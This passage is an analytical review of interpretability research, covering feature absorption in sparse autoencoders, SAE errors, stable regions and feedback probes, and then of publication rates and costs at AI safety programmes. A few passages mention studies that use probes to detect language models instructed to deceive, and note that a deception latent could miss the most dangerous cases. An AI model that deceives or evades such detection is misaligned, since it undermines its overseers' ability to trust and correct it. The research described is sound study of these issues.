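Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction A and "short" as a direction B, both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always starts with S, so B never appears without A, and the activation for "short" is A + B. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature needs both latents at strength 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It could instead use one latent in the direction (A + B)/√2, halfway between the two. At strength √2, this latent rebuilds A + B exactly, with a penalty of about 1.41.

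The autoencoder still needs a latent for the other S-words, and that latent has to be off for "short", or the rebuilt activation would contain A twice. The encoder, the half of the network that computes how active each latent is, can do this by using A − B as the weights for the S latent. An activation that contains A but not B then gives 1, while A + B gives 1 − 1 = 0.

Training changes the weights in small steps, so absorption is much more likely if a little of it already helps. Let δ be the share of A that the "short" latent has taken over. To rebuild A + B, the S latent then needs a strength of 1 − δ and the "short" latent a strength of √(1 + δ²), so the penalty is

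(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

| Share absorbed (δ) | Strength of the S latent on "short" | Strength of the "short" latent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty keeps falling as δ goes from 0 to 1, and the reconstruction stays perfect, so nothing in the loss would stop training partway. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a slightly different case, in which the merged direction may be longer than 1 and the penalty is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. Many autoencoders keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents' activations.

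The argument depends on B never appearing without A. If B sometimes appeared without A, the merged latent would add an A that was not in the activation, and the reconstruction would be less accurate.

The team checked this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They used four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents. The first feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The team then let the second feature appear only when the first was present, still in 5% of the inputs, and the second feature's latent absorbed the first feature. By the calculation above, absorption lowers the average penalty from these two features only slightly, from 0.30 to about 0.27, but even a small reduction is enough when nothing opposes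 it. In a follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the team reported that the merged latent had a strength of 1.42 in this experiment, almost exactly √2.

Real features vary in strength, which makes absorption less complete. A merged latent always adds the two features in the same proportion, so it cannot follow one that changes strength alone. When the team varied the strength of the general feature slightly, its latent stayed on at about 0.2 to make up the difference. The team called this partial absorption. The latent switched off altogether when the general feature dropped to three-quarters of its usual strength. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and quadrupling the penalty then turned the general latent off completely.

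Some autoencoders have no L1 penalty and instead allow a fixed number of active latents. They absorb features too, because using one fewer latent on "short" lets them use another to reconstruct something else.

### The spelling test

To find absorption in a real language model, the team needed a feature with known labels that the model also uses, and they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a prompt to complete, such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activations at the word itself (here, "dog"), trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then searched autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, for the latent that best matched each probe. These autoencoders had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

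None of these autoencoders did as well as the probes. In the sparsest ones, the latent for a letter was usually right when it was active but missed many words. In the least sparse ones, it missed fewer words but also activated on many wrong ones.

The S latent, number 6510 in one autoencoder for layer 3, did fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines both kinds of error) of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. The latent for "short", number 1085, matched the S probe only about a fifth as well as latent 6510 did, but it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the S direction.

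Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this part of latent 1085. They turned off one latent at a time and measured how strongly the model preferred the right letter to the average wrong one. Turning off latent 1085 lowered this score by more than 6 points, while turning off any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Once they had removed the S direction from latent 1085, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. This is the most convincing experiment in the paper. Without it, one could suppose that the model recognises "short" as a word and gets the first letter from somewhere else.

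To measure how common absorption is, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but all the latents for the letter missed. They counted a word as a case of absorption if some other latent had the largest effect on the answer, by at least 1 point, and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more absorption. The team found it in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on two more small models. They concluded that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity would not be enough to fix it.

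The team acknowledges that the measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also cannot be used after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activations at the word itself has little effect.

Spelling may be an unusually bad case, however. A word determines its first letter, so any latent for a single word could absorb the first-letter feature. A feature such as deception isn't tied to particular words, so absorption might affect it less, but researchers can't easily check because they have no reliable labels for when a model is being deceptive. A latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on the most dangerous kind, and reading the passages where it does activate would not reveal this.

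Absorption may also hinder attempts to change a model's behaviour. In another experiment, the team turned off the latent for a word's real first letter and turned on the latent for a different letter. With the best autoencoders, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model give the new letter, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, since turning off a latent does nothing if it was already off.

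### Attempts to prevent absorption

In the artificial data, absorption made a latent represent different things in the encoder and the decoder (the half that rebuilds the activation). *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore proposed tying the two, so that each latent uses the same direction in both. This removed absorption in the simple set-up and also with ten features in nine dimensions, where the features have to overlap, although in the second case the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

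One reader objected that untied autoencoders are much sparser on real problems and that their latents are mostly interpretable. A member of the team replied that extra sparsity is no advantage if it comes from absorption. However, the next post, *Broken Latents*, reported that tied autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B still seemed to have absorption or something like it. In artificial data, tying fails to prevent absorption when the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are true features. This is probably normal for language models, which may have far more features than any autoencoder has latents.

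Measuring absorption has since become standard. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes an absorption score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the score with the example of a latent for words starting with S. The latent misses three out of ten such words, and other latents cover all three, so the score is 30%. A common score makes designs easier to compare, but if it relies on first letters, a design could score well and still absorb other kinds of features.

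Other researchers have reused the spelling task directly. *How do SAE circuits fail* looked at words starting with E and averaged each latent's effect over 5,000 prompts. Two latents had about ten times as much effect as any other. Averaging over that many prompts would hide a latent that matters only for one word, so the result doesn't show that these two latents explain the whole behaviour.

Several papers have proposed new ways to train autoencoders. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction part of the training objective is directly connected to what the language model does, while the sparsity part reflects the researchers' preference. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian dolls, contain nested sets of latents, and the smallest set has to reconstruct the activation on its own. A general latent in that set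 should therefore be less likely to stay inactive on "short" when a specific latent outside the set also represents the word.

Two papers from 2026 change the training objective. *C²R* attributes absorption to the usual penalty, which scores each input separately, so a latent can be on for most S-words and off for "short" without increasing the penalty. It adds a term that favours consistent choices of latents across many inputs, and reports much less absorption without worse reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and reports consistently less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Breaking up these patterns should help when two features merely tend to appear together. It is less obvious why it would help with spelling, because "short" starts with S in any text.

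*HiPACE* (2026), from September, tries to predict when absorption will happen. It compares a compact code, which represents a family of related features by one shared direction, with a code that keeps a latent for each member. If *k* members are active and each differs from the shared direction by α, the compact code becomes cheaper once the sparsity penalty λ exceeds

α²k / (k − 1)

The formula follows from assuming that the compact code incurs a penalty of λ once and loses α² in accuracy for each member, while the other code incurs λ for each member and loses no accuracy. With three active members that each differ by 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.375. In *HiPACE* the general direction replaces the specific features, whereas the LASR team found a specific latent, "short", that replaced the general one. The formula therefore can't simply be applied to the spelling results, and researchers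 who report progress on absorption should say which kind they mean.

### What autoencoders leave out

An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and the part it misses is called the SAE error. In the spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues added this error back so that the autoencoder would not change the model's answers. Attribution graphs also have error nodes, which nobody can interpret. If these nodes account for much of the model's output, a graph explains less than it seems to.

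The AI Safety Camp team that studied planning in Gemma also investigated these errors in the same 2025 edition, and described the results as preliminary in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. They gave Gemma-2-2B sentence openings like "The girl that the assistants hate", which it has to continue with a verb that agrees with "girl" rather than "assistants". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had already introduced a way to find circuits for such tasks. Each component of a circuit is either an autoencoder's latent or its error, and a researcher estimates how much each one affects the choice of verb and keeps those with the largest effects.

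To check a circuit, the team replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is a score for how far the model rates the right form of the verb above the wrong one. "Empty" is the score when every component is set to its average value. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.5.

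The team noticed that this measure is unreliable when the full model is unsure. If the full model scores 1.1 and the empty circuit 1.0, a circuit that scores 0.5 has a faithfulness of −5. A few such prompts can distort the average, so the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 components then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. This average was still misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. The team selected components by a method that needs less compute than the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, so its findings do not refute the original results, but they do show that anyone who reports an average faithfulness should also report how much it varies.

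When the team then removed the errors from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, the circuit could no longer do the task. Removing the errors from the attention heads and MLPs did much less damage. But the circuit recovered completely when the team restored a small group of latents in the later middle layers to their normal values.

So the errors seem to matter mainly because those later latents depend on them. The team suggested that the errors contain half-finished features, since a model may build up a feature over several layers, and an autoencoder trained on a single layer might have no latent for the intermediate stages. To test this, they tried to train a crosscoder, a kind of autoencoder that covers several layers at once, but the training failed. They described a smaller experiment for someone else to try.

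A reader proposed a simpler explanation, which is that removing the error might just give the later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive, so that they stop working properly. This drew on earlier work, which had found that a linear function of the activation can predict only about half of the SAE error and suggested that the rest is a by-product of the autoencoder. One author replied that swapping in the errors from another sentence pushes the model towards that sentence's verb, as if the errors contain information about the sentence. The reader agreed that this makes the simpler explanation much weaker, though both explanations could be partly true. The reader had also suggested a good test, which is to remove the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error separately and see which removal destroys the circuit.

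The team also trained linear probes on the errors to look for features that combine simpler ones, such as "plural and the subject of the sentence". The results were inconclusive.

The team searched only latents for a rhyme plan in Gemma, so it could have missed one in the errors if they do contain half-finished features.

### Small changes that make no difference

Steering and ablation both involve changing an activation and watching the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) examines how the output responds as the change gets bigger. It was also a LASR Labs project, and its last author was Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research.

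The team took two prompts and recorded the activation at the last token of each, just after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again, but replaced its activation with a mixture of the two:

x + α(y − x)

Here x is the activation from the first prompt, y is the activation from the second, and α takes 50 values from 0 to 1. For each mixture, they measured how far the model's final activation had moved from its original position.

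With "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, jumped to a new position around the middle, and then hardly changed again. The team called the flat parts stable regions. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from old books, using models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in bigger models and after more training, and models with random weights had no jump.

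The stable regions seem to be large. Other researchers had divided the space of activations into polytopes, regions within which the network computes a linear function. Between two prompts, the output typically jumped only once, while hundreds or thousands of units inside the network switched sign. A single stable region must therefore contain many polytopes, although the team noted that this is only indirect evidence of its size.

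Janiak and colleagues also proposed, less convincingly, that each region corresponds to a meaning. For a pair like "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate with no jump, and they took this as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. But a steady rate could also mean that there are no stable regions, which is how the team interpreted the same shape in untrained models. The total size of the change would distinguish the two cases, but they plotted each change as a share of the total for that pair, so small and large changes look the same. The team also chose the example pairs by hand, and one of the "similar" pairs ended in "pages of" and "pages in", which differ about as much as "was very" and "was in". A larger analysis of many prompt pairs did support the link with meaning, but the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in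 the bigger Qwen2 models.

If stable regions are common, a negative result from steering is hard to interpret. A researcher who adds a small amount of a direction and sees no effect might conclude that the model doesn't use that direction, even though a push twice as strong would have crossed a boundary. It would be safer to try a range of strengths and report the effect at each one. Methods that estimate a component's effect from the slope at a single point have a similar problem, because the slope in a flat region is close to zero even near a boundary. The camp team used such an estimate to choose the components of its circuits. For the errors in the residual stream, the team compared the estimate with the real effect and the two agreed almost perfectly, so the problem was evidently not serious there.

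It may also depend on the model. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, which the absorption, planning and SAE-error teams mainly used. It would be useful to find out why Gemma is different, and doing so would take no more computing than the original project.

### Reading what a model learned from feedback

Developers often train language models on human feedback. A probe that could detect what a model learned from that feedback by reading its activations would be valuable for safety. In a related project, a 2025 AI Safety Camp team trained linear probes to detect deception in language models.

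Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how well a model had learned the preferences behind the feedback it was trained on. Four of the seven authors listed Apart Research as an affiliation, but that doesn't show that the paper came out of the fellowship. One of the four was Clement Neo, who had worked on the "an" neuron.

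The team trained three small models to write positive film reviews, basing the reward on a published list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). The team then trained sparse autoencoders on the five MLP layers that had changed most and fed the autoencoders' outputs to a probe. The probe's training data came from sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" or "awful". The team assumed that the further a word moved the activations from those for the neutral word, the stronger the feedback it represented. The probe then predicted the feedback for other words, and the team compared its predictions with the original ratings.

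The match was poor. The team measured it with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the probe puts a pair of words in the same order as the ratings. A score of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relationship. The three models scored 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. Even a tau of 0.09 means that the probe ordered only about 55% of the pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%, though the team called this result strong because it was statistically significant (*p* = 0.014).

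The probes did much better at telling positive words from negative ones. For the model with a tau of 0.09, the probe got the sign right for 82% of positive words and 91% of negative words. This accuracy is hard to reconcile with such a low tau. If half the words were positive and half negative, it would give a tau of about 0.25 or more, even if the probe ordered the words within each group at random. Perhaps nearly all the words in the comparison had the same sign, or the team calculated tau and accuracy on different sets of words.

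The method also can't separate the model's errors from the probe's. The team treats the gap between the probe's prediction and the true rating as a measure of how badly the model learned the feedback. For one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, while the true rating was 2.7. The model may have failed to learn that "precious" is a good word, or the probe may have misread a model that had learned it. Marks and colleagues mention both possibilities when they discuss the low correlations. To test the probe, they could have trained a model on deliberately wrong ratings for a few words and checked whether the probe picked out those words.

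In two other tasks, the team trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, either to be helpful and harmless or to be toxic. The probe only had to classify whether a text was of the kind that the training rewarded, and it was right at least 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems of what the models learned from feedback, because a language model can probably distinguish toxic text from polite text before this training. Running the same probe on the models before the training would show how much of the accuracy comes from the feedback. The baseline that the team reports, a probe with random weights for the film-review task, doesn't show this.

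The team also asked GPT-4 to describe the autoencoders' features and pick out those related to the film-review task. These features were two to five times as likely as the average feature to be active when the probe predicted strongly positive feedback. Removing them lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and made no difference in the third. Almost any damage to a model could make its reviews slightly worse, so it would help to know the effect of removing the same number of features at random.

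Marks and colleagues warned that autoencoders can learn features that are not in the original activations, or combinations of several features. Absorption is one way such combinations arise. For example, a feature that GPT-4 labels as "film-related content" may also contain part of the direction for praise. Removing the feature would then lower the reward even if the model's reviews didn't depend on film-related content. The LASR team's test on "short" could settle such a case. Researchers would remove only the direction for praise from the feature, then check whether ablating what is left still lowers the reward.

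## How many projects end in a published paper

The projects in the last two sections all left something to read. Failed projects usually don't, so a search for papers that credit a programme will miss most of its failures. A better way to see how often teams publish is to start from a list of projects and look up what happened to each one. AI Safety Camp published such a list for its 2025 edition.

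A "published" paper can be a preprint, a workshop paper or a main-conference paper. Preprints are posted online without peer review. Workshop papers pass a fairly light review for a side event at a conference. Main-conference papers face tougher reviewers, and in machine learning they count for about as much as journal articles do in other sciences. The best-known of these conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

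### Routes to publication

Every LASR team has to submit a paper by the end of the programme. According to LASR Labs, a preprint is enough, so a team can meet this requirement without its paper passing peer review.

Teams in Apart's Studio only have to write a proposal, but Apart Research reports that many recent proposals went straight into NeurIPS workshops. The fellowship helps teams turn a proposal into a conference paper. Most of this support therefore goes to teams that already have a result from a hackathon.

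SPAR said in its 2025 call for mentors that it requires written reports so that every project has an output other people can assess. A final report or a demo-day talk meets that aim without being a publication. Mentors and participants decide whether to turn the work into a paper, and mentors who need papers for an academic career have more reason to do so.

AI Safety Camp projects don't have to aim for a paper. In 2025, one team handed out flyers in San Francisco for three months, and another helped produce a series of recorded lectures. Some teams were still planning papers when they described their results, and one of them hoped to write at least three, so a count should include only papers that already exist.

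### Five projects from 2025

AI Safety Camp listed five projects under mechanistic interpretability in its 2025 edition. Together they had 48 places, filled by 47 people, because one person was on two teams. By late 2026 their known outputs were these:

| Project | People named | Known output | Peer-reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs | 4 | Preprint, August 2025; conference-series paper, March 2026 | Yes |
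| Mechanistic Interpretability via Learning Differential Equations | 23 | Post with intermediate results | No |
| Towards Understanding Features | 10 | Not traced | Unknown |
| Towards Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability II | 7 | Preprint, August 2025; a separate post | No known acceptance |
| Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Control | 4 | Preprint, August 2025; workshop submission | No known acceptance |

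The first project produced the paper on punctuation. The team submitted it to AAAI, a large AI conference, but it eventually came out in the Findings of EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics, as *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026). Findings volumes publish peer-reviewed papers that reviewers consider sound but that don't get a place in the main conference, so they are less prestigious.

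The team of 23 published only its post, *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*, and some software. The post credits 16 of the 23 and one person who is not on the camp's list. The other seven may have left early or worked on something the post doesn't cover. The team planned to continue, but no later paper is known.

Towards Understanding Features is the hardest project to follow. It had one group in the United States and another in Europe, and the US group mainly worked on individual projects and met once a week. The camp's summary describes three people's research and mentions no paper, but members may still have published separately without using the project's name.

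The fourth project, on planning and autoencoder errors, had two results to write up. Five of its seven members co-wrote the preprint by Nainani and colleagues, and the team described its work on errors in a post.

The last project trained probes to detect deception and produced Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), *Caught in the Act*. The team began work in January 2025, after the deadline for the main ICLR 2025 conference, and submitted to a workshop in mid-February. It is not clear whether the workshop accepted the submission. An anonymous copy of the paper is labelled as under review at ICLR 2025, and a copy that names Boxo and colleagues is labelled as published there, but these labels probably come from the conference's standard template, which prints them on any paper.

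Three of the five projects produced at least a preprint, and one of them had a peer-reviewed publication. The share of participants who became authors was lower, at 13 of 47 (about 28%), because the largest team wrote no known paper. If everyone on the untraced project also published something, the number would rise to 22 (47%).

The three projects that produced papers also had the three smallest teams. This would happen one time in ten even if team size made no difference, so it is only weak evidence. But it fits the coordination problems described earlier, and a newcomer who mainly wants to be an author has some reason to prefer a small team.

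Five projects are too few to estimate a success rate. If every project had the same chance of producing a paper, three out of five would be unsurprising for any chance between about 15% and 95%. The list may also leave out failures, since it has 27 projects and the camp counted 32 in that edition. The camp may have counted some projects differently, or a few may have ended with nothing to report. If one of the missing projects was a failed interpretability project, the share with a preprint would fall from three in five to three in six.

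The category's boundaries are also unclear. Another 2025 project compared brain signals with GPT-2's activations, but the camp listed it under a different heading.

### What the other programmes report

The other three programmes have no equivalent count. Each gives only some of the numbers needed to calculate a rate.

| Programme and period | Papers reported | Known size | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
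| AI Safety Camp, 2025 interpretability projects | 3, of which 1 peer-reviewed | 5 projects, 47 people | Outcome of one project |
| LASR Labs, NeurIPS 2025 | 3 at the main conference | – | Number of teams that could have submitted |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | – | 80 projects, 309 participants | Number of papers |
| Apart Research, to November 2025 | 22 peer-reviewed | 105 fellows | Number of teams, and how many had finished |

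LASR says that one of its three NeurIPS papers was selected for a talk, and that another paper won a best-paper award at an ICML workshop in 2025. Its call for applications doesn't name the papers, so it doesn't show how many are about interpretability. The two LASR papers discussed in the previous section, on absorption and on stable regions, are about interpretability.

Three papers are also hard to turn into a rate without knowing how many rounds they came from. LASR has six supervisors, so it probably has about six teams in a round. If all three NeurIPS papers came from one round, half the teams got into the main conference, and if they came from three rounds, one team in six did. Either rate would be good for a programme that takes people without research experience, but the two would give an applicant quite different expectations.

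Kairos counted SPAR's projects and participants, but no one has published a total of the papers they wrote. Because SPAR requires a final report, nearly every completed project should at least have a written result. SPAR could publish a useful figure by asking mentors, a year after each round, what happened to those reports.

Apart's publication rate is higher when counted from the fellowship than from the hackathons. Apart has had 105 fellows and 22 publications, or about one paper for every five fellows. If fellows worked in teams of four and no team published twice, about 84% of teams published. In teams of two, the share would be 42%. But the fellows had already passed at least one round of selection. Measured against the 485 reports that teams submitted at hackathons, 22 publications is less than 5%. The fellowship figures are more relevant to someone who has just been offered a fellowship,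 and the hackathon figure to someone signing up for a hackathon.

Between June and November 2025, Apart counted one of its papers at the main NeurIPS conference and four at workshops, including a spotlight at the workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Apart's most prominent paper, which ICLR selected for a talk in 2025, tests whether language models use dark patterns, design tricks that manipulate users. That paper is not about interpretability, and Apart does not report how many of its papers are.

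Apart keeps separate counts of the papers its teams produced and the papers alumni wrote later. AI Safety Camp's paper list did not include later work, and people argued about this omission in early 2024.

### The argument about the camp's paper list

A critic commenting on the camp's funding appeal that year pointed out that only two papers on the camp's list dated from 2022 or later, one in what the critic considered a second-tier journal and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic counted 52 participants in the previous edition and called two papers a pretty poor rate, since the 2022 and 2023 teams had both had time to publish.

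The comparison makes the camp look worse than it should. A team usually writes one paper together, so comparing papers with teams would be fairer, and AI Safety Camp counted 14 teams in what appears to be the same edition. The critic may also have expected results too soon. The 2023 edition had been over for less than a year when the critic wrote, and according to the camp, some of its teams had by then published a paper or a post and most were still working. In the 2025 edition, the three preprints came out four months after the programme ended, and the only known peer-reviewed publication took 11 months.

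A donor to the camp replied that the list had only eight papers, going back to 2018, so output had not fallen much. The numbers support this, with six papers from 2018 to 2021 (1.5 a year) and two in the next two years (one a year). If eight papers were spread at random over six years, the last two years would have two or fewer almost half the time.

However, this reply addresses only the criticism that the camp had got worse. The first eight editions had 74 teams and eight listed papers, or about one paper for every nine teams. The list may be incomplete, and many of those teams never intended to write a paper. Even so, someone who joined an early camp hoping to publish would probably have been disappointed.

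Linda Linsefors replied that the list covered only what teams produced directly, and that many alumni, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, had since published a lot more. A year later, Apollo published a paper on detecting deception with linear probes, with Hobbhahn as one of its four authors. Boxo and colleagues, a camp team, cite it in their own paper on the same subject, and the camp's summary says that the two papers' results agree. The camp can claim the team's paper as its own output but not Apollo's, although Hobbhahn is an alumnus.

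Counting everything that alumni publish would overstate the camp's effect, since much of that work might have happened without it. The critic had suggested adding up the research that recent alumni went on to produce, because a few excellent results may matter more than everything else combined, but did not have time to do it. The idea is reasonable, but it also weakens the original complaint, because if a few results account for most of the value, the number of papers is a poor measure of the camp.

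Linsefors also gave her general defence of the camp, that its main value is in training. One reader came to think that the lack of papers was fairly unsurprising in a programme for people at an early stage. That is probably right, but the camp then needs some other evidence that it works, because a paper count of zero doesn't distinguish a team that learned a great deal from a failed project from one that wasted three months.

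### What a paper count can show

A paper is good evidence that a team finished something, since it requires running the experiments, making the figures and writing an explanation that others can check. The share of teams that publish is a fair test of LASR, which promises applicants a published result that will help them get a job. It is a less fair test of SPAR or AI Safety Camp, where people also join for other reasons and have much less time.

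AI Safety Camp asks for far fewer hours than LASR. Its 2025 edition asked team members to commit to at least ten hours a week, or about 520 hours over 13 weeks for a team of four. A LASR team of the same size has about 1,920. If everyone on the camp's five interpretability projects worked exactly the minimum, they worked about 6,240 hours in total, or roughly 2,100 for each of the three papers. That is close to LASR's hours per paper if every LASR team wrote exactly one. The calculation leaves out unpaid work after the programme and any papers from the untraced project. It also treats a preprint as equal to a NeurIPS paper, so it doesn't establish that the two programmes are equally productive. But it suggests that much of the apparent gap between them may come from the difference in hours.

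Some teams also start with earlier work to build on. Chauhan and Geiger presented *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, before the camp began. They had trained GPT-2 on the same set of logic questions that the camp team later used, and found that it gathers information at full stops. The camp team added two more models and new experiments. In the preprint, Chauhan and colleagues thank the camp for hosting the project and providing computing, and Atticus Geiger for guidance when the project was first being developed. The camp clearly helped, but the team had begun this line of research before the three-month program.

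The deception team got its paper by choosing a smaller question. Its members had wanted to work on AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it is trying to, but they decided that this needed too much experimental infrastructure. They started with linear probes instead and had a workshop submission about six weeks later. They spent the next two months on steering, comparing types of probe and studying how reasoning models deceive, none of which is among the paper's main experiments. A count of papers therefore leaves out more than half of the project, even though those two months may have taught the team as much as the first six weeks.

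Supervisors also affect how many projects end in a paper. The punctuation paper has a fifth author, Nandi Schoots, who helped to found the camp but is not on the project's team list. In another 2025 project, on trust between agents, participants helped the researcher Abram Demski revise a paper about his own approach, and two of them became co-authors. Their chance of publishing depended heavily on joining someone who already had a paper under way, though they presumably earned their authorship. LASR's supervisors are likely to have good research questions and experience of getting papers past reviewers, so they would probably have some of the same success at any programme.

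Finally, counting papers gives each one the same weight and leaves out useful posts. *Caught in the Act* reports that probes can tell deceptive arguments from honest ones with more than 90% accuracy in the best case. But the models were told to argue for wrong answers, which the paper acknowledges may not capture true deception. The differential-equations post has no comparable headline result, but it describes which probes failed and suggests why. Someone planning a similar project might save more time by reading the post.

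## How many new researchers a programme produces, and at what cost

If AI Safety Camp exists mainly to train people, it makes more sense to count the researchers it produces than the papers. The camp's organisers paid a research firm, Arb Research, to estimate that number. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and that the camp spent roughly $12,000–30,000 per additional researcher. No comparable estimate is known for SPAR, LASR Labs or Apart Research.

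### From 101 participants to eight

Holton and Yagudin decided what to count by using a simple model of a research field:

output = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Research output can be modelled as the number of researchers multiplied by how hard they work, how well they work, and how well the field matches them with projects (allocation). One argument for focusing on the number of researchers is that it can keep growing, while the other three factors have a ceiling. Another is that a short programme probably can't change how hard or how well people work in the long run. The second argument is stronger, because a 10% rise in any factor raises output by 10%, so a ceiling matters only when the field gets close to it.

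Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every edition of AI Safety Camp, and 24 people, about 10% of all participants, replied. They also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, which ran online and were old enough for later research to have appeared. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that grew out of it. After removing people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin were left with eight of the 101 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

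In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal, although the report later mentions five. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, so Holton and Yagudin also calculated the rate assuming the camp had converted none of the people who didn't reply, which gives four out of 249, or 1.6%. They found the 7.9% estimate most reasonable and were 70% confident that the rate was between 5% and 10%.

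The step from 21 people to eight mostly sorts people by background, not by whether the camp made the difference. It could keep a beginner who was going to join the field anyway, and it would exclude an experienced machine-learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety. The rule about follow-on work may also exclude some of the clearest successes. Holton and Yagudin considered Lucius Bushnaq the most impactful of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. He spent two years continuing his project from the sixth edition, so if his later publications all came from that project, the tracking would have missed him.

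### The cost formula

To get a cost, Holton and Yagudin divided the camp's yearly budget by the number of people it converts:

cost per new researcher = budget / (conversion rate × participants)

They assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000, the two ends of the range the organisers had proposed. Their four results are in the table's 10% and 5% rows. The other rows apply the same formula to the other rates in their report.

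| Basis for the conversion rate | Rate | Cost at $60,000 | Cost at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Called the camp pivotal (4 of 24) | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Top of the report's range | 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Plausibly changed course (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Bottom of the report's range | 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
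| Pivotal, counting everyone who didn't reply as a no (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The $12,000–30,000 range in the report's summary comes from the middle two of the four results. These pair the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. That would make sense if a better-funded camp turned a larger share of its participants into researchers, but nobody has tested this. The 10th edition cost $189,000, which would be $19,000–38,000 for each new researcher with 100 participants.

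The rate is also based on only eight people. If the 101 were a random sample of the people the camp might admit, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 4.1% to 14.9%, and the cost from about $4,000 to $73,000. A 70% interval, which matches the confidence that Holton and Yagudin gave, would run from about 5.6% to 11.2%. Their range is slightly narrower, so it accounts for little more than sampling error and hardly allows for uncertainty about whether the camp caused the change.

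The formula also leaves out participants' time. The camp now asks each person for 140 hours, so 100 participants work 14,000 hours. With five to ten converts, that is 1,400 to 2,800 hours of mostly unpaid work for each new researcher, or very roughly a year of full-time work. The other participants benefit from their hours too, but a funder who looks only at the budget will underestimate the resources the camp uses.

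Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which they estimated at $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work and $53,000 for a year of someone's training. For this comparison they used a cost of about $40,000 per new researcher, which is above their headline range. They tentatively concluded that creating new researchers was slightly better than funding a typical project.

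A new researcher still needs a salary. If the same funder pays it for three years at $80,000 a year, the total is $240,000, so whether the camp spent $12,000 or $30,000 at the start makes little difference. Whether the person's research is worth funding matters far more, but the report did not assess this. Holton and Yagudin recognised that the camp is a better deal when a university, company or government pays the salary. A commenter added that a new project displaces whichever project was only just good enough to get money, rather than the next-best one, and one of the authors agreed.

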